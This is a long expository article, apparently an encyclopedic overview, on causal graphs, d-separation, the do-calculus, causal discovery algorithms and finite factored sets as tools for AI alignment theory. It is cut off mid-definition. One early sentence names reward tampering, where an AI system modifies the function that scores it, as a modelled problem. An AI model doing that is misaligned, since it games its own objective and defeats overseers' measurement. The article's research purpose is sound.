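# Causal graphs, finite factored sets and influence diagrams in AI alignment theory

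## Variables, graphs and conditional independence

Causal graphs, finite factored sets and causal influence diagrams are three mathematical languages for describing how variables depend on one another, and in what order. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed causal graphs, in which points stand for variables and arrows for direct causes. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, introduced finite factored sets in 2021. Instead of arrows, a factored set uses a set of possible outcomes together with a way of writing it as a product of independent parts. Researchers largely at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with some points marked as an agent's decisions and others as its goals. All three are used in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue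 what people intend. It is less clear whether Garrabrant's way of inferring time order from probabilities differs fundamentally from Pearl's, and whether a theorem proved in one of the languages holds in the others. Both questions depend on conditional independence and on d-separation, the rule for reading conditional independence off a graph.

People who study AI agents want a mathematics of causality because many of their questions are causal. In *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues count agency, intention, harm, manipulation and deception among the concepts that rest on causality. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering, where an AI system modifies the function that scores it, among the problems that researchers have already modelled with causal diagrams. In *Math for AI safety*,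 Levine (2026) gives the example of a thermostat whose output someone has wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. An agent that kept succeeding across such rewirings would need a model of which mechanism does what. An agent also chooses an action for the sake of what follows it, and on the view in MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), the consequence in that sense causes the action, although the action happens first. The essay avoids this loop by placing an abstract model of the consequence before the action and the physical consequence after it. This requires a theory in which a rough and a detailed description of the same thing can stand at different points in time.

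### Outcomes, variables and partitions

Suppose we toss two fair coins and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The *sample space* is the set of all possible outcomes, and here it has four. A *variable* is a function that assigns a value to each outcome in the sample space. Let X be the result of the first coin, Y the result of the second, and S their sum.

| Outcome | Probability | X | Y | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
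| 00 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every variable divides the sample space into groups of outcomes that share a value. These groups form a *partition*, meaning that they are non-empty, do not overlap and together cover the whole space. X gives the partition {00, 01}, {10, 11}, while S gives {00}, {01, 10}, {11}. The variable 1 − X has different values from X but gives the same partition, so the two carry the same information. One partition is *finer* than another if outcomes that share a part in the first always share a part in the second. The combined variable (X, Y) has a different value for each of the four outcomes, so its partition is finer than that of S, which puts 01 and 10 in the same part. When one variable determines another in this way, *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) calls the second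 *derived* from the first. S is derived from (X, Y), but not from X alone.

A set of four outcomes has 15 partitions, and so 15 variables that differ in what they reveal about the outcome. Anyone who draws a causal graph picks only a few of these as nodes. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) objects that quite a bit of the causal information people credit to the statistics comes from this choice of variables. Factored sets grew out of that objection.

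### Independence and conditional independence

Two variables are *independent* if the probability of every pair of their values is the product of the separate probabilities, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y). The coins are independent, since each pair of results has probability 1/4 = 1/2 × 1/2. X and S are not, because the probability that S = 2 rises from 1/4 to 1/2 once the first coin has come up heads.

*Conditional independence* is the same requirement applied once a third variable is known. X and Y are independent given Z if P(x, y | z) = P(x | z)P(y | z) for all values x and y and every z of positive probability. The two coins are no longer independent given their sum S. If S = 1, each coin still has a 1/2 probability of heads, so the product rule would give two heads a probability of 1/4, but the true probability is 0 because two heads would make the sum 2. The rule holds for S = 0 and S = 2, where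 both coins are certain, but conditional independence requires it to hold for every possible value of S. Learning a variable can therefore remove independence, and it can also create it, as the chain below shows.

### Directed acyclic graphs and factorisation

A *directed acyclic graph*, or DAG, is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to their start. The nodes with an arrow into a given node are its *parents*, and the nodes one can reach from it along the arrows are its *descendants*. In the uses that matter here each node is a variable. A probability distribution *factorises* over the graph if one can build it by multiplying together, for each variable, its probability given its parents:

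P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

For the coins the natural graph is X → S ← Y, and the formula reads P(x, y, s) = P(x)P(y)P(s | x, y).

The arrows missing from a graph determine which distributions it rules out. Any distribution over three variables A, B and C factorises over the graph with arrows A → B, A → C and B → C, because P(a)P(b | a)P(c | a, b) is just the chain rule of probability. Removing A → C changes the formula to P(a)P(b | a)P(c | b), which many distributions don't satisfy. If the variables are binary, this reduces the number of free parameters from seven to five. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) makes the same point about causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one variable may influence another and only a missing arrow adds an assumption.

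An arrow gets its causal meaning from a claim about interventions, which describes what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. The definitions so far include no such claim. The graphs A → B and B → A, for example, allow exactly the same distributions, because P(a)P(b | a) = P(b)P(a | b).

### Chain, fork and collider

Arrows can connect three nodes in a row in three essentially different ways. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not come from any study.

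In a *chain*, A → B → C, let A be a fair bit, B a noisy copy of A, and C a noisy copy of B, where each copy is right with probability 0.8. If A = 1, then C = 1 happens through either two correct copies or two errors, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If A = 0, the probability is 0.32, so A and C are dependent. But if B is known to be 1, then C is 1 with probability 0.8, whatever A was. In general, A and C are independent given B in a chain, because P(a, c | b) = P(a)P(b | a)P(c | b)/P(b) = P(a | b)P(c | b).

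A *fork*, A ← B → C, has a common source. Let B be the fair bit and let A and C each copy it with 80% accuracy. If B is unknown, the probability that C = 1 is again 0.68 when A = 1 and 0.32 when A = 0. Once B = 1 is known, it is 0.8 in both cases. All eight joint probabilities are the same as in the chain, so no amount of passive observation can distinguish the two.

A *collider*, X → S ← Y, behaves the opposite way. The two coins are independent until someone reveals their sum, and even partial information about the sum makes them dependent. Suppose a node D, with an arrow S → D, equals 1 if at least one coin shows heads. Given D = 1, three outcomes remain, and the first coin shows heads in two of them, a probability of 2/3. That probability falls to 1/2 if the second coin is heads and rises to 1 if it is tails. Learning about a descendant of a collider therefore makes the causes dependent,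 though less strongly than learning the collider itself.

### d-separation and its theorem

The rule of *d-separation* applies these three patterns to graphs of any size. A path is a sequence of distinct nodes in which an arrow joins each to the next, in either direction. Let J, K and L be sets of nodes with none in common. L *blocks* a path if at least one of these holds:

1. The path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in L.
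2. The path contains a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in L.

L *d-separates* J from K if it blocks every path between a node in J and a node in K. A path that L does not block is open.

Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, describe a graph in which node 2 has arrows to nodes 3 and 4, both of these have arrows to node 5, and node 6 is a descendant of 5. Two short paths join 3 and 4. The set {2} blocks the path through node 2 because that node is the middle of a fork and is in the set. It also blocks the path through node 5 because that node is a collider and neither it nor any of its descendants is in the set. So {2} d-separates 3 from 4. The set {2, 6} does not, because including node 6 opens the path through the collider. Conditioning on more variables can therefore destroy a separation, which tends to seem odd to people used to "controlling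 for" everything available. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds every node separated from a given set in time proportional to the number of arrows.

The justification for the rule is a theorem from 1988:

*L d-separates J from K in a graph if and only if the variables in J are independent of those in K, given those in L, in every probability distribution that factorises over the graph.*

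D-separation is *sound*, meaning that if L d-separates J from K in the graph, then J and K are independent given L in every distribution that factorises over the graph. It is also *complete*, meaning that if L does not d-separate J from K, then J and K are dependent given L in at least one such distribution. No sound rule that uses only the arrows can therefore find more independences than d-separation does.

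The words "in every" carry much of the theorem's content. An open path does not show that two variables are dependent in the distribution at hand, only that some choice of numbers makes them so. Still, most choices do. Meek (2013), in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, shows that an independence the graph does not imply holds only where the probabilities satisfy a polynomial equation, and that the solutions of such an equation fill none of the volume of the space of possible parameters. The chain gives a small case (the algebra is an illustration, not Meek's own example). Let p₁ and p₀ be the probabilities that B = 1 when A is 1 and when A is 0, and let q₁ and q₀ be the probabilities that C = 1 when B is 1 and when B is 0. Then

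P(C = 1 | A = 1) − P(C = 1 | A = 0) = (p₁ − p₀)(q₁ − q₀).

With the figures above, this is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the difference between 0.68 and 0.32. A and C are independent only if one of the two brackets is exactly zero, meaning that one of the copies carries no information.

The theorem requires an acyclic graph. In *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025) review its failure in cyclic graphs and propose a different separation rule for them.

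### The Markov condition and faithfulness

A distribution satisfies the *Markov condition* for a graph if each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. This is equivalent to factorisation, and to requiring that every d-separation in the graph hold as an independence in the distribution. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) sets out the equivalence.

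*Faithfulness* is the converse of the Markov condition. It requires every independence in the distribution to correspond to a d-separation in the graph. If both conditions hold, the d-separations match the independences exactly, and the graph is called a *perfect map* of the distribution. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums up the Markov condition as "no correlation without causation" and faithfulness as "no causation without correlation". These slogans are imprecise because zero correlation does not imply independence.

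Faithfulness can fail by coincidence. Suppose that exercise (X) affects weight gain (Y) in two ways. It lowers the chance of weight gain directly, and it also raises appetite (M), which makes weight gain more likely. The graph has the arrows X → M, M → Y and X → Y. Let a big appetite have probability 0.75 with exercise and 0.25 without. Let the chance of weight gain start at 0.5, go up by 0.4 with a big appetite and down by 0.2 with exercise. Then:

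- without exercise, the chance of weight gain is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6;
- with exercise, it is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.6.

X and Y are independent even though an arrow joins them directly, and no set of nodes can block a direct arrow. Changing 0.75 to 0.8 in the exercise group breaks the balance, giving 0.62 against 0.60. By Meek's theorem, an exact cancellation like this has probability zero if the parameters are drawn from any smooth distribution. But near-cancellations are still a problem in practice. Reliably telling 0.62 from 0.60, at the usual error rates, requires more than nine thousand people in each group, and Meek accepts that the interesting difficulties with real data come from such cases.

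Some systems are designed to cancel influences. Kennaway simulated a simple controller that holds a quantity steady against outside disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the quantity it directly acted on, and of −0.999 with the disturbance, which it was linked to only indirectly. Small changes to the parameters do not remove the pattern. The system contains a feedback loop and Kennaway measured correlation, not full independence, so the example does not refute Meek. But it does weaken the idea that cancellation is always a coincidence. A device that keeps something steady is about the simplest goal-directed system, so alignment theorists have more reason than most to be wary of assuming faithfulness.

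Derived variables cause a different kind of failure. In the coin graph, with D reporting whether at least one coin shows heads, X and Y together fix S. Given both coins, S has only one possible value and is trivially independent of D, yet the path S → D stays open. This is true whatever the coins' biases. The theorem still holds, because some distributions that factorise over the graph make S a noisy count that gives information about D beyond what the coins give. But faithfulness fails, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that when variables are deterministically related, there is in general no DAG that satisfies both faithfulness and the Markov condition.

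## The case for Pearl's graphs: interventions and causal discovery

So far the graphs have only restricted which probability distributions are possible. Pearl makes the stronger claim that we can use a single causal model to work out what an observation reveals about the rest of a system, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) bases the whole theory on two principles. One defines what would have happened as the solution to a modified version of the model's equations. The other, d-separation, connects the structure of the equations to independences in data.

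### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* has four parts:

1. a set of background variables U, which the model leaves unexplained;
2. a set of variables V, which the model explains;
3. for each variable in V, a function that gives its value from its parents in V and from background variables;
4. a probability distribution over U.

All the randomness is in the background variables, U. If the equations contain no loops, these variables determine all the others. The causal graph has an arrow from X to Y if the equation for Y uses X, and a two-headed arrow between X and Y if they share a background influence.

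If each equation has its own background variable and these variables are independent of one another, the model's distribution satisfies the Markov condition, whatever the functions are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), Pearl thinks large-scale systems are deterministic and the apparent noise comes from causes the model leaves out. The philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who wrote the other standard work on the subject, treat the Markov condition more as an empirical assumption. They defend it partly by arguing that randomised trials already rely on a special case of it.

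To model the intervention do(X = x), we replace the equation for X with X = x and leave every other equation unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows into X. A randomised trial does something similar by using a coin flip, rather than the patient's circumstances, to determine who gets the drug.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1. Let U be a patient's age, rescaled so that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. X is the treatment and Y = 1 means recovery:

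- X = 0 if U ≥ 0.8, and X = 1 otherwise;
- Y = 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.1X, and Y = 0 otherwise.

The physicians give treatment 0 only to the oldest fifth of patients. Treatment 0 would cure anyone younger than 0.4, while treatment 1 cures only those younger than 0.3, so treatment 0 is better. (The original example leaves the gap between the two as a parameter, and 0.1 is an illustrative value.)

Someone who sees only the clinic's records would conclude the opposite. Everyone on treatment 0 is too old to recover, so P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0. Patients on treatment 1 are younger than 0.8, and those younger than 0.3 recover, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. But if we replace the physicians' rule with the same treatment for everyone, we get P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.4 and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.3. Age is a *confounder*, a common cause of treatment and recovery, and here it reverses the ranking of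 the two treatments.

The same equations also answer questions about individuals. Suppose a patient received treatment 1 and did not recover. Would treatment 0 have worked? Pearl's method has three steps, applied here to the clinic as an illustration:

1. *Abduction*: update the background variables on the evidence. The patient's age must be between 0.3 and 0.8.
2. *Action*: replace the treatment equation with X = 0.
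3. *Prediction*: solve the new equations. The patient recovers if younger than 0.4, which has probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

This is a *counterfactual* in Pearl's sense. The order of the steps matters because the evidence comes from the world in which the patient received treatment 1. If someone had first intervened with treatment 0 and then seen no recovery, the probability of recovery given that evidence would be zero.

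Bareinboim and colleagues call the three activities seeing, doing and imagining, and each generally requires more knowledge than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates imagining with a man called Ted, who was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. Suppose 11% of exposed people develop the disease and 6% of unexposed people do, with no confounding. A trial could measure only these two figures, and they leave the probability that Ted would have stayed healthy without the asbestos anywhere from about 0.45 to 1. It is 0.05/0.11 if 6% of people would get cancer either way and exposure adds another 5%. It is 1 if asbestos gives cancer to 11% of people and protects a different 6% from it. American civil courts ask whether the harm more probably than not depended on the exposure, and the range extends to both sides of that 50% threshold. A graph with its probabilities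 is enough for seeing and doing, but counterfactuals usually need the equations too.

### From observations to the effects of actions

People rarely know the equations, but they can often compute the effect of an action from the graph and passive data. In the factorisation formula, an intervention on X removes the factor for X given its parents and leaves the others unchanged.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency (K) that she cannot detect. The deficiency makes her more likely both to eat a banana (B) and to get a migraine (M), so the graph is B ← K → M. The deficiency has probability 0.2. Cheryl eats a banana with probability 0.9 when she is deficient and 0.1 when she is not, and the probabilities of a migraine are the same.

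On banana days, the probability of a deficiency is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, which makes the probability of a migraine about 0.65. On other days it is about 0.12. But if Cheryl sets B herself, the probability of a deficiency stays at 0.2, and the probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 whether she eats the banana or not. If a banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine is worth −20, the observed probabilities give expected values of about −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining. The interventional probabilities give −4.2 and −5.2, so she should eat the banana. Pearl recommends the second calculation for rational agents in general, as causal decision theory does.

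For harder graphs there is the *do-calculus*, a set of three rules for turning expressions that contain do into ones that don't. Each rule checks for a d-separation after some arrows have gone from the graph. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus* gives, for sets of variables X, Y, Z and W:

1. *Dropping an observation.* P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.
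2. *Exchanging an action for an observation.* P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and out of Z.
3. *Dropping an action.* P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X, and without the arrows into any members of Z that are not then ancestors of W.

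In Cheryl's case, removing the arrow into B leaves no path from B to M. Rule 3 then gives P(m | do(b)) = P(m) = 0.26. Rule 2 gives P(m | do(b), k) = P(m | b, k), because K blocks the only path between B and M. This is a simple case of Pearl's *back-door* adjustment. If a set S contains no descendants of X and blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σₛ P(y | x, s)P(s).

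Two proofs from 2006 show that the calculus is complete, meaning it can derive every interventional probability that the graph makes computable from ordinary conditional probabilities. If the rules can't derive a probability, passive data can't determine it without further assumptions. The data must also cover the relevant cases. Adjusting for age would fail at the clinic even if it recorded every patient's age, because no patient younger than 0.8 ever received treatment 0.

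### Which graphs the data can tell apart

All of this assumes the graph is known. *Causal discovery* is the task of inferring it from data. Its classic methods use only conditional independences, so they can at most identify a *Markov equivalence class*, a set of graphs that all have the same d-separations. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows that two DAGs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two parents are not linked.

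By this test A → B and B → A are equivalent, so independence data on two variables cannot show which way the arrow points. A third variable may help. The chain A → B → C, its reversal and the fork A ← B → C are all equivalent, but the collider A → B ← C has a set of independences that no other DAG on three variables shares. If the Markov condition and faithfulness hold, data with those independences therefore determine the direction of both arrows.

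Other kinds of evidence can reveal more about the graph. If the equations are linear and the noise is not Gaussian (bell-shaped), the joint distribution of two continuous variables determines which one causes the other, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls remarkable. Meek proved that for discrete variables with unrestricted functions, passive data cannot narrow the possible graphs beyond the equivalence class. Experiments can narrow them further. When there are no hidden common causes, intervening separately on all but one of the variables is always enough to identify the whole graph.

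### The PC algorithm, step by step

The PC algorithm is named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who introduced it in 1991. Verma and Pearl's recovery algorithm takes the same approach but searches less efficiently. It is the basis of what Pearl later called IC, for "inductive causation".

Take four variables: rain, a sprinkler on a timer, whether a path is wet, and whether someone falls on it. Suppose that the true graph is Rain → Wet ← Sprinkler with a further arrow Wet → Fall, and that every relationship is noisy. (The example is illustrative, and the steps follow Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*.)

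1. Link every pair of variables. This gives six links.
2. Test each linked pair for independence, first unconditionally, then given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. If a test finds independence, delete the link and record the set that separated the pair. Rain and Sprinkler are independent from the start, so their separating set is empty. Wet separates Rain from Fall and Sprinkler from Fall. Only the three links to Wet remain.
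3. Find each unlinked pair with a common neighbour, and make the neighbour a collider if it is not in the pair's separating set. Wet is not in the set for Rain and Sprinkler, so the algorithm draws Rain → Wet ← Sprinkler. Wet is in the set for Rain and Fall, so it is not a collider between those two.
4. Direct any remaining link that has only one possible direction, given that new colliders and cycles are not allowed. An arrow from Fall to Wet would make Wet a collider between Rain and Fall. The arrow must therefore be Wet → Fall.

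The algorithm has recovered the whole graph without any information about when things happened. The graph also implies that drying the path would prevent some falls but preventing falls would not dry the path, even though nobody has run either experiment. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) likewise describes PC as a map from independences in passive data to independences under intervention.

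With real data, the results depend on the statistical tests. If a test misses a real dependence, the method deletes a true link, and the wrong separating set can then misdirect arrows elsewhere. Averin and colleagues consider the tests arguably the most fragile part of the method in practice. Verma and Pearl noted that the number of samples a reliable test needs grows exponentially with the number of variables it conditions on.

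### Hidden common causes

PC assumes that the data include every common cause of the variables. Without that assumption, some of its arrows become ambiguous. Suppose an unmeasured weather system brings both rain and dew, and the dew wets the path. The data would show the same independences even if rain had no effect on the path. The arrowhead at Wet then means only that the wet path does not cause the rain.

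We can still infer the arrow from Wet to Fall. If a hidden variable L affected both, then Rain → Wet ← L → Fall would be a path with a collider at Wet, and conditioning on Wet would make Rain and Fall dependent. But in the data they are independent given Wet. Verma and Pearl call a variable a *genuine cause* of another if the arrow between them appears in every model consistent with the data. They call the variable a *potential cause* if the arrow appears in some of these models and the reverse arrow in none. Here Wet is a genuine cause of Fall, while Rain is only a potential cause of Wet.

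FCI ("Fast Causal Inference") extends PC to allow for hidden common causes. It needs extra tests, because a variable's neighbours may no longer be enough to separate it from the others. Each end of a link in its output has an arrowhead, a tail or a circle, where a circle means that the independences don't determine which of the other two marks is correct. FCI can be far slower than PC, but *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) notes that it is sound and complete even with hidden confounders. The same paper warns that most discovery algorithms rely heavily on faithfulness, which real datasets often violate.

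### What discovery takes for granted

Even with FCI, and with perfect statistical tests, discovery from independences relies on several assumptions:

- someone has already supplied a suitable list of variables;
- the Markov condition and faithfulness both hold;
- no variable is a deterministic function of the others.

The usual defence of faithfulness is methodological. If two variables are independent, a graph that implies this is better than one that needs effects to cancel exactly by chance. Some failures are also detectable, because no DAG is faithful to the distribution. Failures caused by determinism are harder to dismiss as coincidence. Verma and Pearl acknowledge that their models cannot completely represent deterministic nodes, which require a refined version of d-separation.

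Even the Markov condition can fail if the variables are badly chosen. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X, Y and Z are unrelated quantities, but someone records only the sums X + Y and Y + Z. The sums are dependent, though neither causes the other. A variable can also be too coarse. If a common cause varies continuously but the data only record whether it was high or low, its effects will normally still be dependent conditional on that record.

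### Where the variables come from

Garrabrant objects to taking the list of variables as given. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may reason carefully from the wrong variables, and Garrabrant would like a theory of inference in which the reasoner can question the list too. In the path example, the list affects whether PC can orient any arrows. If nobody records the sprinkler, PC returns Rain — Wet — Fall with no arrows, although the rain, the path and the falls are unchanged.

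One response would be to start from the sample space and include every variable that can be defined on it. But many of these variables are deterministic functions of one another, and Garrabrant finds no tools in the early chapters of Pearl's book *Causality* for inferring time order among such variables from passive data. The disagreement is also philosophical. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Garrabrant holds that a variable is only the information it carries. On this view, if X and X′ are exact copies, it makes no sense to ask which of them influences Y. The question does make sense in a causal graph, because someone could intervene on X and leave X′ alone.

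Defenders of Pearl's approach can reply that choosing the variables is a separate task. In *Causes and Explanations*, Pearl and Joseph Halpern accept that what counts as the cause of a particular event depends on the modeller's choice of variables. They call this "a feature of our model, not a bug", because people can then argue about which model better represents the world. They were not writing about causal discovery, but the point carries over to some extent, since critics can at least challenge a causal claim that depends openly on a list of variables.

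Machine learning researchers have since made the choice of variables a research problem. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, observe that most work on causality starts with the variables given, and they pose the problem of discovering high-level causal variables from low-level data such as the pixels of an image. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) similarly notes that a table of data comes with its variables, leaving only the arrows and equations to learn, whereas a learner given a video must first divide the scene into variables. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) treats finding the right variables as a central part of scientific discovery.

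According to *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), the best result one can usually hope for is to recover each variable up to its label and an invertible change of its values. In the terms used for the coins, that means recovering the variable's partition. The two camps are closer here than their philosophies suggest, since both treat a variable and its relabelled copy as the same discovery. A weaker result recovers only groups of variables, with the members of each group still mixed together.

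*From Observation to Insight* points out that learning separate variables from observation alone is provably impossible without the right built-in assumptions, because infinitely many representations fit the same observations equally well. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) reviews methods that use paired observations from before and after an unknown intervention, time sequences with known intervention targets, or data from several environments. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses only observational data from a single setting, but it assumes that the hidden variables are discrete and that each measurement depends on only a few of them.

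The reply therefore answers part of Garrabrant's objection. Researchers who use causal graphs do not have to accept the variables they are given, and they now have theorems about when better ones can be recovered. But those theorems require other assumptions or richer data in place of the given list, whereas Garrabrant wants to start with only a set of outcomes and one distribution over it. A better list also does not solve the problem with determinism. If a model contains both a detailed and a rough description of an event, the rough one is a function of the detailed one, however well researchers choose the variables.

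## The case for finite factored sets: time and independence from a product structure

Finite factored sets allow rough and detailed descriptions of the same event from the start, because every partition of the set of outcomes counts as a variable. Two coin flips have four outcomes, which give 15 variables, while three flips have eight outcomes, which give 4,140.

The motivation for finite factored sets comes largely from the study of agents. In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant considers one agent simulating another. A causal diagram of the two needs the same structure in several places, with some nodes as rough copies of others. Physical copies are never perfect, since one of two identical calculators may break. But in a model that ignores breakdowns, each calculator's answer is a function of the other's. Garrabrant and colleagues give the similar example of a gas, whose temperature is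 a function of the kinetic energies of its particles.

The modeller still has to decide which outcomes to tell apart. Garrabrant claims only that this takes fewer assumptions than choosing a list of variables. Finite factored sets have no arrows, so the order of the variables has to come from the product structure.

### Factorisations

A *factorisation* of a set of outcomes is a collection of partitions, called *factors*. If we pick one part from each factor, exactly one outcome must lie in all the parts we picked. No factor may put every outcome into a single part, since it would then not distinguish between any of them.

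The results of the two coins, X and Y, form a factorisation because each pair of results corresponds to exactly one outcome. X and the sum S do not form one, because no outcome has X = 0 and S = 2. A partition presents a set as a sum of separate pieces, while a factorisation presents it as a product, as a rectangle is the product of its two sides.

The numbers of parts in the factors must multiply to the size of the set. A four-element set can therefore be factored into either one factor with four parts or two factors with two parts each. Garrabrant lists the four factorisations of {0, 1, 2, 3}. The last column translates them into coin results, reading 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 00, 01, 10 and 11. M is a new variable that records whether the coins match.

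| Factors | Their parts | In terms of the coins |
|---|---|---|
| the number itself | {0}, {1}, {2}, {3} | the pair (X, Y) |
| small or large; even or odd | {0, 1}, {2, 3}; {0, 2}, {1, 3} | X; Y |
| small or large; outer or inner | {0, 1}, {2, 3}; {0, 3}, {1, 2} | X; M |
| even or odd; outer or inner | {0, 2}, {1, 3}; {0, 3}, {1, 2} | Y; M |

A set with a prime number of elements has only one factorisation. For other sizes the number grows quickly, from 61 for six elements to 1,681 for eight and more than 4 × 10²¹ for 24. Garrabrant was surprised to find this sequence of counts missing from the standard catalogue, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and added it in April 2021.

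A *finite factored set* is a finite set together with one of its factorisations. When the set models a random process, Garrabrant treats the factors as independent sources of randomness, whereas the nodes of a causal graph can depend on one another. Suppose B is an unreliable copy of a bit A. A and B cannot both be factors, because B depends on A. The factors are A and a bit R that is 1 if there is a copying error and 0 otherwise. B equals A if R = 0 and the opposite of A if R = 1. Factors have much the same role as the background variables of a structural causal model, which also determine everything else.

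### History, order and orthogonality

The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. If the factors are X and Y, the history of X is {X} and the history of Y is {Y}. A constant has an empty history because its value doesn't depend on the coins. Each of the other 12 partitions, including those of S and M, has the history {X, Y}.

This definition works only if there is a single smallest set of factors that fixes the variable, contained in every other set that does. Suppose the factors in H fix a variable V, as do the factors in K. Take two outcomes, s and t, that agree on every factor H and K have in common. Because the factors form a product, some outcome u matches s on the factors in H and t on all the others. Garrabrant calls such a hybrid a chimera. V has the same value at s and u, which agree on H, and at u and t, which agree on K. V therefore has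 the same value at s and t, so the common factors are enough to fix it. In a finite set, we can repeat this argument until only the smallest set is left.

One variable is *before* another if its history is contained in the other's. It is *strictly before* if its history is also smaller. In the copying example, A has the history {A} and B has the history {A, R}, so A is strictly before B. Only a constant is strictly before a factor.

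A rough description is never later than a detailed one, because any factors that fix the detailed variable also fix every function of it. This is the property Garrabrant wanted for agents and their rough models of consequences. But a rough description is not always strictly earlier. If each particle's energy is a separate factor, the temperature of a gas depends on all of them, so it has the same history as the full list of energies. To be strictly earlier, the rough variable must ignore at least one factor altogether. (The application to the gas is illustrative.)

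The order also depends on which factorisation we use. If the factors are X and Y, neither coin is before the other. If the factors are X and M, the history of Y becomes {X, M}, and X is strictly before Y. Someone with only data must therefore infer which factorisations fit it.

Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common. Garrabrant and colleagues call this structural independence. We can also define "before" using only orthogonality, since V is before W exactly when every variable orthogonal to W is also orthogonal to V. If the history of V contains a factor that the history of W lacks, that factor is itself a variable orthogonal to W but not to V. Garrabrant thinks this view of time is natural and would still apply outside the theory of factored sets.

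Orthogonality does not depend on the probabilities. If both coins are fair, M is independent of X, because the coins match with probability 1/2 whatever the first one shows. But with X and Y as factors, M and X are not orthogonal, since both histories contain X. Their independence disappears if the second coin is slightly biased. If it shows heads with probability 0.51, the chance of a match is 0.51 when the first coin shows heads and 0.49 when it shows tails. Garrabrant and colleagues also use this example, but they bias the first coin, which would leave M and X independent.

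### Histories in the Game of Life

In the talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant illustrates these definitions with the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends only on its own present state and those of its eight neighbours, so the starting board determines every later board.

A board with 2n + 1 cells on each side has (2n + 1)² cells. Each cell gives one factor with two parts, one for outcomes where the cell starts alive and one for outcomes where it starts dead. The set of outcomes contains every possible run of the game, one for each way of filling in the starting board. The game normally has an infinite grid, so Garrabrant considers only cells whose state the starting board fully determines. The usable area therefore loses its outermost ring at every step.

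Whether a particular cell is alive at time t is a variable, and its history is the set of starting cells that can affect it. They form a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells, so there are nine at time 1 and 25 at time 2. Garrabrant built small patterns within the game to check that every starting cell in such a square can make a difference.

The order of two cells then depends on how their squares overlap. For example, let P be the state of the central cell at time 1, and let Q be its state at time 2. P's nine starting cells are all among Q's 25, so P is strictly before Q. Let T be the state at time 1 of the cell three columns to the right of the centre. T's square does not overlap P's, so P and T are orthogonal. It shares three starting cells with Q's square, so Q and T are not orthogonal. Once we know the states of those three cells, Q and T become orthogonal, because they share no other starting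 cells.

Garrabrant compares histories to past light cones in physics. An event's past light cone contains everything that could have influenced the event, and it contains the smaller past light cones of earlier events on the same path.

However, this order does not always match the order in clock time. The combined state of all 25 starting cells in Q's square is a fact about time 0, and its history consists of those 25 cells. P describes the board at time 1, but it is strictly before that combined state because "before" in a factored set means depending on only some of the same factors.

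### Conditional history

Learning a fact can make independent factors depend on each other, so conditional history needs a more careful definition. Let E be an event, meaning a set of outcomes that we know contains the true one. The history of V given E is the smallest set of factors H that meets two conditions:

1. *Sufficiency*: any two outcomes in E that agree on the factors in H have the same value of V.
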